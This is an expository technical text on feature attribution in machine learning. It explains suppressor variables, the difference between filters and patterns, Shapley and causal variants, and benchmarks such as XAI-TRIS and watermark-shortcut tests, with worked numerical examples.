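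## When correct weights mark features unrelated to the label

An attribution map can be misleading even when the attribution method is correct. This happens with suppressor variables, such as the weight of the empty bowl in the flour example, which improve the prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppressors are common when a model compares two measurements. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus from activity before and after the stimulus. The response is the difference between the two, so the classifier may put a large weight on the earlier activity. Someone who reads the weights as a map of the response would wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

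### Why the noise determines the weights

Kindermans and colleagues use an example with two features. Each data point is

x = (1, 0)·y + (1, 1)·e

where y is the label, a number between −1 and 1, and e is random noise unrelated to y. The first feature is y + e and the second is e. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly, so the best linear model has weights (1, −1).

If the label y is 0.5 and the noise e is 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. Input-times-gradient gives (2.5, −2). The label contributes (0.5, 0) and the noise contributes (2, −2), which cancels in the output. Kindermans and colleagues call these two parts of the data the signal and the distractor, and they consider (0.5, 0) the correct attribution. But (2.5, −2) is also correct about the function, since setting the second feature to zero would raise the output by 2.

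The weights must have a dot product of 1 with the signal direction (1, 0), so that the output recovers the label at its original scale, and a dot product of 0 with the noise direction. If the noise direction is (1, k), the only weights that meet both conditions are (1, −1/k).

| Noise direction | Signal direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
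| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The second feature is unrelated to the label in every row, but its weight changes in size and sign. Changing the signal direction has much less effect. With noise along (1, 1), a signal along (1, 0.5) gives weights of (2, −2) and a signal along (0, 1) gives (−1, 1). The weight vector gets longer or changes sign, but it stays on the same line because it must be perpendicular to the noise.

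If the noise is instead independent across features and equally strong in each, no choice of weights can cancel it. The best weights are then proportional to the signal in each feature, so they can be read as showing where the signal is.

### A classifier with one suppressor

Wilming and colleagues study a version in which the noise doesn't cancel completely. The label z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is z plus noise with variance s₁², and the second is only noise, with variance s₂². The two noise terms are Gaussian with correlation c.

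The best weights follow from asking what the second feature reveals about the noise in the first. Given x₂, the best guess for that noise is (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂. Subtracting the guess leaves

x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ = z + remaining noise,

where the remaining noise is independent of x₂ and has variance s₁²(1 − c²). Nothing else in the data helps to predict the label, so the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). Wilming and colleagues scale them to length 1.

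With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are (0.703, −0.711), so the feature unrelated to the label has the larger weight in absolute value. That weight is justified because using the feature reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

The largest weight can even fall on a feature that is almost uncorrelated with the label. In an example by Haufe and colleagues, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The first feature's correlation with the label is 0.83, the second's is 0.04, and the weighted sum's is 0.92. Keeping only the features with the largest weights would therefore discard the informative one first.

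The next table gives the scores for the classifier with weights (0.703, −0.711). Scores that depend on the input use (1.5, 1).

| Method | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME on raw feature values | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline), SHAP with marginal averages | 1.054 | −0.711 |
| SHAP with conditional averages | 0.576 | −0.233 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
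| Weight deletion | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern (covariance with the output) | 0.905 | 0 |
| Conditional-mean plot | 0.809 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 |

Marginal averages fill in an unknown feature without regard to the known one, and conditional averages take the correlation into account. Permutation importance is the increase in squared error after shuffling one feature's values across the data, and weight deletion is the increase after setting its weight to zero. A conditional-mean plot shows the model's average output among all inputs that share a given value of one feature. FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of that average. (The Integrated Gradients scores use the correct formula, not the one with squared inputs that Wilming and colleagues printed.)

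The conditional mean shows most directly how a score of zero arises. Among inputs with a given x₂, the first feature averages (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂. Multiplying this average by the first feature's weight gives a term that exactly cancels the suppressor's term, so the average output is zero for every value of x₂.

Wilming and colleagues say these methods give zeros because they use the statistics of the training data, including its correlations. Using those statistics is necessary but not sufficient, since SHAP with conditional averages uses the same correlations and still gives the suppressor −0.233. It even gives the suppressor 0.123 at the input (1.5, 0), where the suppressor's term in the model is zero. The last three methods all relate the output to one feature at a time. SHAP also measures what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, which is a lot for a suppressor.

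The same happens when Shapley values divide up R², the share of the label's variance that a least-squares model explains. R² is 0.556 with the first feature alone, zero with the suppressor alone, and 0.776 with both. The suppressor therefore gets half of the 0.22 it adds to the first feature's R², or 0.11. Wilming and colleagues derive a negative score instead because they fix the length of the weights at 1, whereas a refitted least-squares model can't explain less after gaining a feature.

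A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change in the input that would flip the decision, also alters the suppressor. For the input (1.5, 1), the nearest point on the decision boundary is (1.259, 1.244), so the suppressor changes slightly more than the informative feature.

### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the label from the data. They contrast it with the pattern, the direction in which the data vary with the label. For linear models, they derive a way to convert one into the other.

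Let ŝ = w·x be the model's output. We look for a vector a that describes how the features vary with this output:

x = a·ŝ + ε

The remainder ε has to be uncorrelated with ŝ, so that a accounts for everything in x that varies linearly with the output. Assume that all averages are zero, multiply both sides by ŝ and take the average. The remainder drops out, and we get Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is itself a weighted sum of the features, Cov(x, ŝ) equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The pattern is therefore

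a = Σw / Var(w·x).

For the Gaussian classifier, Σ has the rows (1.8, 0.506) and (0.506, 0.5). Multiplying it by the weights gives (0.905, 0), and dividing by the output's variance of 0.636 gives a pattern of (1.42, 0). (Wilming and colleagues use only the covariance of the noise here, which changes the first number but not the zero.)

Filters are proportional to patterns exactly when Σw is a multiple of w. Haufe and colleagues write that this happens only if the features are uncorrelated, but a lack of correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two correlated features with equal variances and equal weights have equal entries in the pattern, while two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1 and equal weights have a pattern proportional to (4, 1).

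The conversion relates features to the model's output, which may differ from the label. Suppose the model in Kindermans and colleagues' example had learned the weights (1, −0.5), so its output is y + 0.5e. If y has variance 1/3 and e has variance 1, the pattern is (1.43, 0.86). The suppressor now has a large entry because the output still contains noise. Haufe and colleagues warn about this and advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

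Fitting a model by least squares makes its errors uncorrelated with every feature, so each feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the label. Anyone could therefore compute the same pattern, apart from its overall scale, without training a model. The pattern also gives an exact copy of the informative feature the same score as the original, even if the model ignores the copy. It describes the data well but isn't faithful to the model's function.

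Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped the signal. The weights of a logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that favours weights of zero raised it to 0.65, but the converted patterns reached between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label did about as well. All the models, including the sparse one, had large weights in a corner of the channel grid where only the distractor was active, so sparsity alone doesn't make a model safe to interpret.

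Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. They trained classifiers on the magnetic brain signals of 28 people choosing between familiar and new options, then converted the weights to patterns before comparing brain regions. They write that this ensures the results reflect "genuine physiological engagement", but the conversion alone can't ensure that, because any noise left in the classifier's output also appears in the pattern.

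### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by treating each unit as a linear model with its own filter and pattern. They estimate which part of each unit's input is signal, then judge the estimate by how well a linear model can predict the unit's output from the rest of the input. If the rest still predicts the output, the estimate has missed some of the signal.

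They argue that older methods make the same kind of estimate implicitly. LRP in effect treats the whole input as signal, which gives attributions of (2.5, −2) in their example instead of (0.5, 0). DeconvNet and Guided Backprop assume that the signal points in the direction of the weight vector. This gives a signal of (0.25, −0.25), and multiplying it by the weights attributes 0.25 to each feature, which also differs from (0.5, 0).

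LRP's assumption that the whole input is signal always meets the criterion, because it leaves nothing over from which to predict the output. Kindermans and colleagues avoid this by restricting the estimate to the form a·(w·x), a fixed direction a multiplied by the unit's output. The best direction is then Haufe and colleagues' pattern, Cov(x, y)/Var(y), where y now stands for the unit's output before the ReLU.

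ReLUs require another step. A ReLU discards negative values, so the weights only need to cancel the distractor when the unit is on. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for inputs that switch the unit on and another for those that don't. The pattern for active units is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

where E₊ is an average over inputs that switch the unit on and E is an average over all inputs.

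Both of their methods then run an ordinary gradient computation but replace each unit's weights. PatternNet replaces them with a₊ and returns an estimate of the signal. PatternAttribution replaces them with the feature-by-feature product of the weights and a₊, and returns each feature's contribution through the signal. In the two-feature example, with a₊ = (1, 0) and an output of 0.5, both return (0.5, 0).

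When the relation between input and output is linear, a₊ equals the linear pattern only if the distractor averages zero. Kindermans and colleagues state the equality without this condition. Suppose y is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the noise e has an average of 2. Then E[y] is 0, E₊[xy] is (4/3, 1), and the formula gives a₊ = (4, 3), which gives the suppressor three-quarters as much credit as the informative feature. The error comes from mixing an average over active inputs with one over all inputs. Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] turns the numerator into a covariance among active inputs and gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). This could matter in practice, because the inputs to most layers of a ReLU network are never negative and so rarely average zero.

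Knowing the signal at each unit also doesn't guarantee a good map for the whole network. Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution, among other methods, loses information about the later layers.

### The statistical association property

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model from importance as a statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has the second. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this into a requirement for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if a non-zero score for a feature implies that the feature and the label are statistically dependent. Their argument runs as follows:

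1. People use attribution maps to diagnose problems in models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to choose interventions.
2. All of these uses require that a highlighted feature is associated with the label.
3. The popular methods also highlight features that aren't.
4. So the popular methods can't reliably serve these purposes.

People disagree about whether every use of the maps requires the highlighted features to be associated with the label. Nobody seriously disputes how the maps are used, and the Gaussian classifier is enough to show that the popular methods highlight suppressors.

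Whether an explanation of a diagnostic model should highlight such a feature depends on what someone wants to find out. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may reject the model for relying on something irrelevant. But a developer who wants to know whether the model would still work without age needs to see that the model uses it, and a score of zero for age would be misleading. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers need this information, and they conclude that no single explanation can meet everyone's needs.

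The same ambiguity affects searches for bias and shortcuts. A hiring model may have a non-zero weight on sex because it exploits a link between sex and the label, or because it removes the effect of sex from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks in images, where a watermark that acts purely as a suppressor can get a high score although the model has learned no shortcut. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish bias or a shortcut on its own.

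An intervention can aim to change the model's output or the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* considers loan applicants who want a better score from a bank's model. Using a logistic regression trained on real loans, the researchers set each applicant's features to their averages in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values were computed with marginal averages than with conditional ones. This is expected for a linear model, because w_i(x_i − μ_i) is exactly how far the score falls when feature i moves to its average. These applicants don't need the association property. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know more than the model's function, but association isn't enough either, because treating a symptom associated with a disease may leave the disease unchanged.

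### The case for the function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a causal argument to defend attribution based on the function alone. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the model. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so the effect of changing one of them can be found without knowing how the data arose.

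One example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on data where both features are fair coin flips that always agree. At (1, 1) the output is ½ above its average. Shapley values with conditional averages give each feature ¼, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. With marginal averages, x₂ gets zero, which is correct because the model never uses it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports the same effect in a linear model of mortality, where conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index even though the model didn't include it.

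That paper doesn't present this as a defect in every setting. Another of its experiments used real gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The response was fitted with a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40, because credit spread to correlated genes that the model had left out.

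They call conditional Shapley values "true to the data", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the choice between the two versions as a controversy in these terms. But being true to the data in this sense is different from having the association property. Conditional Shapley values fail the standards of both sides, because they credit a feature unrelated to the label on the Gaussian classifier and one the model doesn't use in Janzing and colleagues' example.

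*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against confusing attribution with causal effects in the world, a warning both sides would accept. Its description of gradient-based scores as associational is harder to defend, because the gradient for the Gaussian classifier's suppressor is −0.711 even though the suppressor has no association with the label or the model's output.

### A case against each view

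An example from Haufe and colleagues is awkward for the functional view. The label y and the second feature x₂ are independent, and the first feature is x₁ = y − x₂. The best model has weights (1, 1), so its output x₁ + x₂ equals y. The output is therefore independent of x₂, even though x₂ has a weight of 1. If x₂ rises by 1 in the world, x₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same.

The weight is still correct, because it describes what happens if x₂ changes while x₁ doesn't. But suppose the label is always 1 or −1. Then x₁ and x₂ always add up to 1 or −1 in real inputs, so any small change to x₂ alone produces an input that can't occur. The gradient describes the model's behaviour only on such inputs.

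The weight on x₂ is still useful. If the sensor for x₂ fails and reports zero, the output becomes y − x₂, and the weight of 1 correctly predicts this error. The pattern is (1, 0), so it can't be used to predict the error. Whether the model "uses" x₂ therefore depends on whether the link between the two features might break. The functional view describes the formula correctly, but it doesn't justify reading a score as "the output varies with this feature."

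The association property is a problem when the label is the XOR of two features. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either feature alone leaves the chance that the label is 1 at 50%, but knowing both determines the label. Neither feature is associated with the label on its own, so any method with the property must give both a score of zero, even if the model is always right.

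Haufe and colleagues give the example of discovering that a disease depends on an interaction between unknown genes. If each gene alone is unrelated to the disease, a method with the property can't find them, which counts against the claim that discovery requires the property.

If a feature only had to be associated with the label once the other features are known, both XOR features would qualify, but so would suppressors. Even unlimited data on the features and label can't always separate the two cases. Suppose the label is a secret bit, x₂ is a random key, and x₁ is the encrypted bit, which differs from the secret whenever the key is 1. These three variables have exactly the same joint distribution as in the first story, where both features cause the label. But here the key is a suppressor, which has nothing to do with the secret and only helps to undo the encryption.

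### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. Their example, a label that is the product of two 0-or-1 variables, doesn't quite show this, because the chance that the label is 1 rises from ¼ to ½ when one of the variables is 1. XOR would work, since neither variable alone changes that chance. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which.

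An ordinary Shapley value averages how much learning a feature changes the expected label, over different sets S of features that are already known. Cc-Shapley replaces observing the features in S with setting them from outside, written do(S), which cuts them off from their usual causes:

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

One of their examples is a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates at breakfast + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it.

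A patient with a glucose value of 135 has about a 37% probability of diabetes. If the patient also ate 100 carbohydrates at breakfast, well above the average of 60, the probability drops to 0.3%, because the breakfast explains the high glucose. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.036 for glucose and −0.183 for carbohydrates, and someone could take the negative score to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. cc-Shapley gives carbohydrates a score of zero because it sets the glucose value by intervention. This breaks the link between glucose and breakfast, so carbohydrate intake is no longer informative about the disease. The glucose score stays at 0.036.

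The method also gives different attributions for the two ways the XOR data could arise. When both features cause the label and the label is 1, each feature gets ¼. When one feature is an encrypted bit and the other is its key, the encrypted bit gets ¼ and the key gets zero.

Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives a feature zero attribution if the causal graph contains no open path between the feature and the label. This implies the association property as long as every open path produces a statistical association. In XOR, each feature has an open path to the label but no statistical association with it on its own, so cc-Shapley can still credit the features.

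The causal version, cc-Shapley, also corrects misleading signs, which the association property doesn't address. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but when the model also uses the patient's blood sugar, ordinary Shapley values suggest that a high index lowers the risk. The association property allows a non-zero score of either sign because the index is associated with the label, while cc-Shapley gives the expected sign.

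With these improvements, cc-Shapley loses completeness. For the patient with the large breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 0.147 below the average, but the cc-Shapley values add up to +0.036. The definition also includes only the label and its causes, not a trained model. The scores therefore describe the world and don't measure faithfulness to a model, so they can't show whether a particular model behaves as it should.

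It is also hard to apply. Someone has to supply the causal graph or infer it under strong assumptions. The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, and each set requires fitting more models. The graph also requires each feature to mean the same thing throughout the dataset. This is true of blood glucose but not of a pixel, which may show a bird in one photograph and the sky in another.

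## Tests with known answers on nonlinear and convolutional networks

Researchers can't read the correct explanation directly from a trained convolutional network, but they can design tests in which part of it is known. They can generate images in which only certain pixels are related to the label, then test whether an attribution map marks those pixels. They can also build a network in which part of the input can't affect the output, then test whether the map is faithful to the function the network computes. Most of the tests below are of the first kind.

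### A linear starting point

The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* has 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. Two blobs of opposite sign depend on the label, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the label adds blobs in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner is therefore unrelated to the label, but a classifier can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

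The researchers trained logistic regressions, which reached nearly perfect accuracy at the highest signal strength. They measured each map by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from the label's pattern has a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while Haufe and colleagues' pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. Some methods, including LRP, gave the upper right corner much higher scores than the lower left, which contains only the signal.

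The pattern succeeds partly because the benchmark defines a pixel as important if it varies with the label, which is exactly what the pattern estimates. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also returned nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, which is correct in this benchmark only because the signal is always in the same place.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this test to nonlinear tasks. Their images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T-shaped or L-shaped tetromino, a figure made of four square blocks. There are four tasks:

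- In the linear task, the image contains either a T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them.
- In the rigid task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

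The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels near a shape become suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the linear task, and fully connected and convolutional networks on all four. Average test accuracy was between 85.8% and 100%. They compared sixteen attribution methods with simple baselines that don't use the model, such as edge detectors. Their measures included the share of the total absolute score that falls on the shapes, and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of the score would have to move, and how far, to match the shapes.

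No method was best in every test. On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on the rigid and XOR tasks. The two networks could also have very different maps even when both were accurate. On the rigid task with smoothed noise, the fully connected network classified 99.5% of the images correctly and the convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's maps matched the shapes much better.

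PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the nonlinear ones, and worst where the shape moves. They were the best methods on the XOR task, where both shapes are always present in the same places. (That result covers only the fully connected network, because the convolutional one had trouble converging in the software these methods required.)

Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because they adjusted the signal strength separately for each background. In the multiplicative task, the signal parameter was 0.64 with white noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) controlled for this better by keeping the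 signal strength of the XOR task fixed while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. Every method except the one they proposed got worse, so correlated noise seems to cause at least part of the decline.

The answer key for the XOR task also doesn't match its description. Clark and colleagues describe the marked pixels as those that depend statistically on the label, but no single pixel is associated with the label on its own, just as neither of two coin flips is associated with their XOR. A method with the statistical association property would therefore return a blank map and fail the test. The key marks pixels that are informative together, which is a more sensible standard.

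### Watermarks and brightness

If an edge detector can match attribution methods on artificial shapes, the methods may be responding to whatever stands out in an image. *Feature salience* tests this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some of which have a translucent watermark. In the confounded training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so a network can use it as a shortcut. In the balanced set, half of each class has it, and the third set has no watermarks.

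The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

In the first row, the confounded network's performance drops sharply when the watermark no longer indicates the class, which shows that the network relies on the watermark. An attribution method that detects shortcuts should therefore highlight the watermark more for this network than for the balanced one.

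All five methods tested did so, but only slightly. The researchers divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, whatever the training set. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained 2% or 3%.

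This is strong evidence against inferring a shortcut from a highlighted watermark. The paper also concludes that the scores are largely independent of the model, which is less certain. Watermarks received the highest scores in the network trained without them, but those scores may be faithful to the function it computes, because watermarks also affected its output. Its AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images had a watermark, presumably because it had never learned to ignore them.

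Taking absolute values may also hide a shortcut. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights in the watermark's area, half of them 1 and half −1. Adding 0.1 to every weight raises the output by 100 for a watermark of brightness 1, which could easily decide the class. But the average absolute weight stays at 1, because half the absolute values rise to 1.1 and half fall to 0.9. The sum of the signed contributions would show the change.

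Another experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The networks performed about as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and a stabilised form of basic LRP, the watermark now lowered the scores in its area instead of raising them. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for two of the three training sets.

A linear model predicts this reversal. Since wx + b = −w(1 − x) + (b + w), the model can compensate for the new encoding by flipping the sign of its weights and adjusting its bias. If the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8, the absolute score |w|x doubles. In the reversed encoding, the pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.2 and the score falls by two thirds, because the zero baseline now stands for white and a bright pixel is close to it. Deconvolution (another name for DeconvNet) doesn't multiply by the input, and its scores still rose. The LRP-αβ scores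 also rose, which this argument doesn't explain.

In a second study, the researchers changed the brightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with each image represented by its hue, lightness and saturation. The confounded network's AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced images, so it clearly relied on brightness. For every method except Deconvolution, the lightness channel's share of the attribution scores rose with the image's brightness, regardless of how the network had been trained.

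The formula for input-times-gradient gives the same result. Lightness averaged 1/3 in darkened images, 1/2 in normal ones and 2/3 in brightened ones. If hue and saturation average 1/2 and all the weights are equally large, lightness receives 25%, 33% and 40% of the total absolute score, respectively. Deconvolution came closest to detecting the shortcut. It gave lightness a larger share in both darkened and brightened images than in normal ones, but only for the confounded network.

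### Removing correlations from the inputs

Suppressors exist because features are correlated, so removing the correlations before training might help. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on XAI-TRIS images of 8 by 8 pixels. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The paper compared four versions of whitening, all of which keep each new feature matched to one pixel, with partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that can't be predicted from the other pixels.

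Three of the four whitening transformations brought scores nearly back to their white-noise levels, on average across sixteen attribution methods and all four tasks. The improvement varied between methods and networks. Partial regression and the fourth transformation, which depends on the order of the pixels, helped less.

The researchers also worked out the best linear classifier for two features, one of them a suppressor. The result was the opposite in this case, with partial regression the only transformation that gave the suppressor a weight of zero.

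The Gaussian classifier with weights (0.703, −0.711) shows why. Sphering, one of the three successful transformations, multiplies the data by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The best weights for the transformed features are proportional to (0.821, −0.319), so the size of the suppressor's weight falls from about 101% to 39% of the informative feature's. But the second transformed feature, −0.319x₁ + 1.641x₂, contains some of x₁ and has a correlation of −0.32 with the label. Its weight is correct for this new feature and is misleading only when someone displays it at the position of x₂.

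Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 1.012x₂, which is proportional to the output of the original classifier. The new classifier needs only this feature, so the suppressor gets a weight of zero. But the pipeline still subtracts 1.012x₂, now in a step that the map doesn't cover, and a failure of the second sensor would cause the same error as before.

Clark and colleagues write that this result won't hold with more features, but for a linear classifier it does. Let a_d be half the difference between the two class averages of feature d. The best classifier is proportional to a·Σ⁻¹x, and the part of x_d that the other features can't predict is

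r_d = (Σ⁻¹x)_d / (Σ⁻¹)_dd.

The weight of r_d is therefore a_d(Σ⁻¹)_dd, which is zero for every suppressor, however many features there are. This assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ and that Σ is known exactly. Smoothed noise makes each pixel almost predictable from its neighbours, so the remainders are tiny and hard to estimate. This and the nonlinear tasks probably explain the weak results in the experiment.

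### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues adapted the pattern to nonlinear models with a method they call PatternLocal. It starts with the weights w of a linear approximation to the model near the input, which can come from LIME or the gradient. It then looks at how the training data near that input vary with the approximation's output, ỹ = w·x:

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Both the covariance and the variance give nearby training examples more weight, and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate.

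Gjølbye and colleagues give an example that combines XOR with a suppressor. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. A perfect model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets the same score as x₁. They derive a PatternLocal map proportional to (1, 2, 0), which gives x₃ a score of zero.

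The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method is supposed to use those near the input. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the correlation that identifies x₃ as a suppressor disappears from the data, and the map turns back into the gradient. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d each have a variance of 1, and the weight of a training example follows a Gaussian curve around the input with standard deviation h. The suppressor's score is then about 1% of the first feature's when h = 10, 29% when h = 1, and 75% when h = 0.3.

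On the XAI-TRIS tasks, PatternLocal did better than the other methods on XOR and rigid images, except that edge detectors matched or beat it on rigid shapes with smoothed noise. The procedure was favourable because the researchers tuned each method's settings to bring its maps as close as possible to the right answers on separate validation images, and in practice nobody has right answers to tune on. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, while the gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backprop had none.

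The second, more realistic dataset consists of real brain scans with artificial lesions. A convolutional network has to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the distance between the scores and the lesions, and the share of the total score outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only scores above 0.9 on a scale where the highest is 1.

| Method | Distance | Share outside | Distance, top scores | Share outside, top scores |
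|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Over all scores, PatternLocal did worse than the gradient methods and even the edge detector. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the top scores a more realistic comparison, and on those PatternLocal had the smallest distance. But the share outside the lesions directly measures false positives, which PatternLocal is meant to reduce, and by that measure Integrated Gradients was still well ahead on average, though its results varied greatly between images. PatternLocal and LIME were also at a disadvantage because they scored whole patches, which can't follow a lesion's outline.

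### Patterns inside a trained network

Kindermans and colleagues tested how well patterns capture the signal at each unit of VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal from the unit's input and looked for the linear function of the remainder that correlated most strongly with the unit's output. Their quality measure is 1 minus this correlation, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

In the linear example with features y + e and e, the pattern (1, 0) leaves only noise and scores 1. The weight direction gives an estimated signal of (0.5y, −0.5y), which leaves 0.5y + e in both features. If y has variance 1/3 and e has variance 1, the correlation between this remainder and the output is 0.28, so the score is 0.72.

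Kindermans and colleagues fitted their estimates on half of the ImageNet training images, fitted the linear functions on the other half, and tested both on 50,000 further images. The weight direction captured some of the signal in the first layer but was little better than a random direction in the higher layers. The linear pattern and the two-part pattern, which treats active and inactive units separately, both did much better. They were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part pattern was best in the fully connected layers.

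This confirms that trained units in a deep network cancel structured noise, as the linear analysis suggests. It doesn't test association with the label or faithfulness to the network's function, because the measure concerns each unit's own output. For example, if a unit responds to grass, a perfect estimate of its signal will show grass.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran a deletion test on whole maps, replacing up to 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour. The two-part pattern did best by a large margin, and a random order did worst. The linear pattern was second worst, behind the weight direction and input-times-gradient, although it had done far better than the weight direction on single units.

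The two-part pattern may do better because it takes the ReLU into account, but combining layers is a problem even without ReLUs. In the same linear example, the model subtracts the second feature from the first. Inserting a layer that copies both features changes neither the function nor its pattern, (1, 0).

PatternNet now works backwards in two steps. The output unit's pattern is (1, 0), so the whole signal goes to the first copy. That copy depends only on the first feature, but the second feature varies with it, so the copy's pattern is (1, 0.75). This is also the final result, and it gives the suppressor three quarters of the informative feature's score. The second step has brought back the noise that the output unit cancelled. In general, multiplying the patterns of successive linear layers gives the pattern of the whole model if the units between them are uncorrelated, which is rare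 in trained networks. PatternAttribution also multiplies by the weights, and in this example it still returns (1, 0).

### Gradients on a block without a digit

The signal's position can also change from image to image, as in the rigid task. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) studied this case in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other is uninformative. The gradient maps of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks, which the researchers called feature leakage. The leakage disappeared when the digit was always in the top block.

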